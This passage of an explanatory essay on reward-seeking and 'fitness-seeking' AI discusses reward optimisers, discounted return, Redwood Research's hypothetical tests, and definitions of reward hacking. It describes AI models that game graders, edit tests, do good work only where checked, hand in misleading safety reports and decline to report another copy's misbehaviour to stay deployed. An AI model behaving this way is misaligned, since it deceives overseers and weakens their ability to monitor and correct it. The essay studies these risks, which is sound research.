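|---|---|---|
| Must the model represent reward or the grader? | No | Yes |
| What is the test? | Whether it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward | Whether its behaviour follows its beliefs about what the grader rewards |
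| Is it a matter of degree? | The test asks for a reliable choice | Yes |

If a model writes a working program and uses single quotation marks because it thinks the grader likes them, it is seeking reward by the 2026 definition. But it has also finished the task, so we don't know which it would choose if the task and the reward conflicted. The broken promise doesn't show this either, because finishing the task and pleasing the grader required the same action.

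The model that answered 4 comes closer, since it gave up the task for the reward. But the researchers chose that transcript as an illustration, and the model didn't interfere with the reward signal, so it doesn't contradict Turner's prediction. The prediction is narrower than the 2022 essay's definition of a reward optimizer. A model that reliably gave even numbers to please a grader could fit the definition without contradicting the prediction.

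The growth of the gap also fits Turner's account of how training works. A model that had read about graders could sometimes think about what they check, and each time this succeeded, training would make such thoughts more likely. The result fits less well with Turner's expectation that reward would remain a secondary concern, because the late snapshot's honesty depended so heavily on reward. The formula leaves open whether a model will come to pursue reward.

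### Pursuing selection in other forms

A model can care about being selected without caring about reward itself. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris introduced the wider term "fitness-seeker" in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They ask what actions a motivation would lead to in training, and then how much those actions would help that motivation influence the model's behaviour once it is in use. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes several things a fitness-seeker could want.

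One is the total reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Another is the return on a single action, which is the reward that follows it, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a model can earn a reward of 10 now or 11 at the next step. A model that seeks the largest total reward takes the 11, while a model that seeks return takes the 10, because the later reward is discounted to 9.9. If training gives a single undiscounted reward at the end, as is common for language models, the two motivations produce the same behaviour, so training can't separate them.

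A model might instead pursue deployment, even if that meant less reward now. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical test in which developers genuinely give a model full control of its own training inside a sealed container. If it believed the offer, a model that pursued immediate reward would set its reward to the maximum and reveal its aim, while a model that pursued deployment would behave well. If developers trained against every model that failed, they might be left with models that are harder to detect.

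The difference also affects whether one copy of a model can safely monitor another. A copy that pursues only its own reward has no reason to protect the other, so it will probably report misbehaviour if reporting earns reward. A copy that aims to keep the model in use might not report it, because developers could respond by withdrawing the model.

The contrastive study cannot distinguish between these motivations. A model would also adopt the grader's preferences about quotation marks if it wanted to be deployed and expected developers to keep whichever version the grader rated highest.

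Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that misbehaviour in current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, though it calls the misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent". It predicts that fitness-seekers would be safer in some ways than models with a shared long-term plan, because many would take little to satisfy and they wouldn't automatically cooperate with one another. A more immediate danger is that they would do well only where somebody might check, so a company that relied on them for safety research could receive reports that looked thorough but were wrong. The analysis is openly speculative, and poor work doesn't prove the motive, since a model trying its best might also do badly at tasks on which it had received little useful feedback.

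Redwood Research leaves out models that have only learned a fixed trick, such as listing the expected answers whenever a test is broken. These models may score well, but they have no general aim that would lead them to a new trick in a different situation.

### What makes a solution a hack

People call such tricks hacks because they have an intended task in mind. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is 1 for each. A proxy that rewards only the attic can be hacked, because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally ignores the kitchen but can't be hacked, because one clean room never scores higher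 than two.

Now suppose the owner values the kitchen three times as much as the attic and doesn't care about the bedroom. The second proxy can be hacked after all, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean kitchen. Neither the robot nor its reward has changed. To call its behaviour a hack, we need to know which outcomes somebody preferred before the robot started cleaning.

This is easy to supply when a model edits the tests for a program, since almost nobody asks for a program that only appears to work. It is harder when the people involved want different things. In the study by Højmark and colleagues, the fictional grader and the leadership it contradicts both belong to OpenAI. The researchers treat the leadership's stated wishes as the developer's intent and the grader as a departure from it. That is reasonable, but a company that announces one thing and rewards another has given two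 instructions, and someone has to decide which counts.

Developers can also change the intended task. In inoculation prompting, they write training instructions that request or permit the exploit, so a model that edits the tests is doing what it was told. Højmark and colleagues report that this can partly prevent models trained on such exploits from misbehaving elsewhere. The grader rewards the same edit with or without the permission, but the model can learn different things from that reward.
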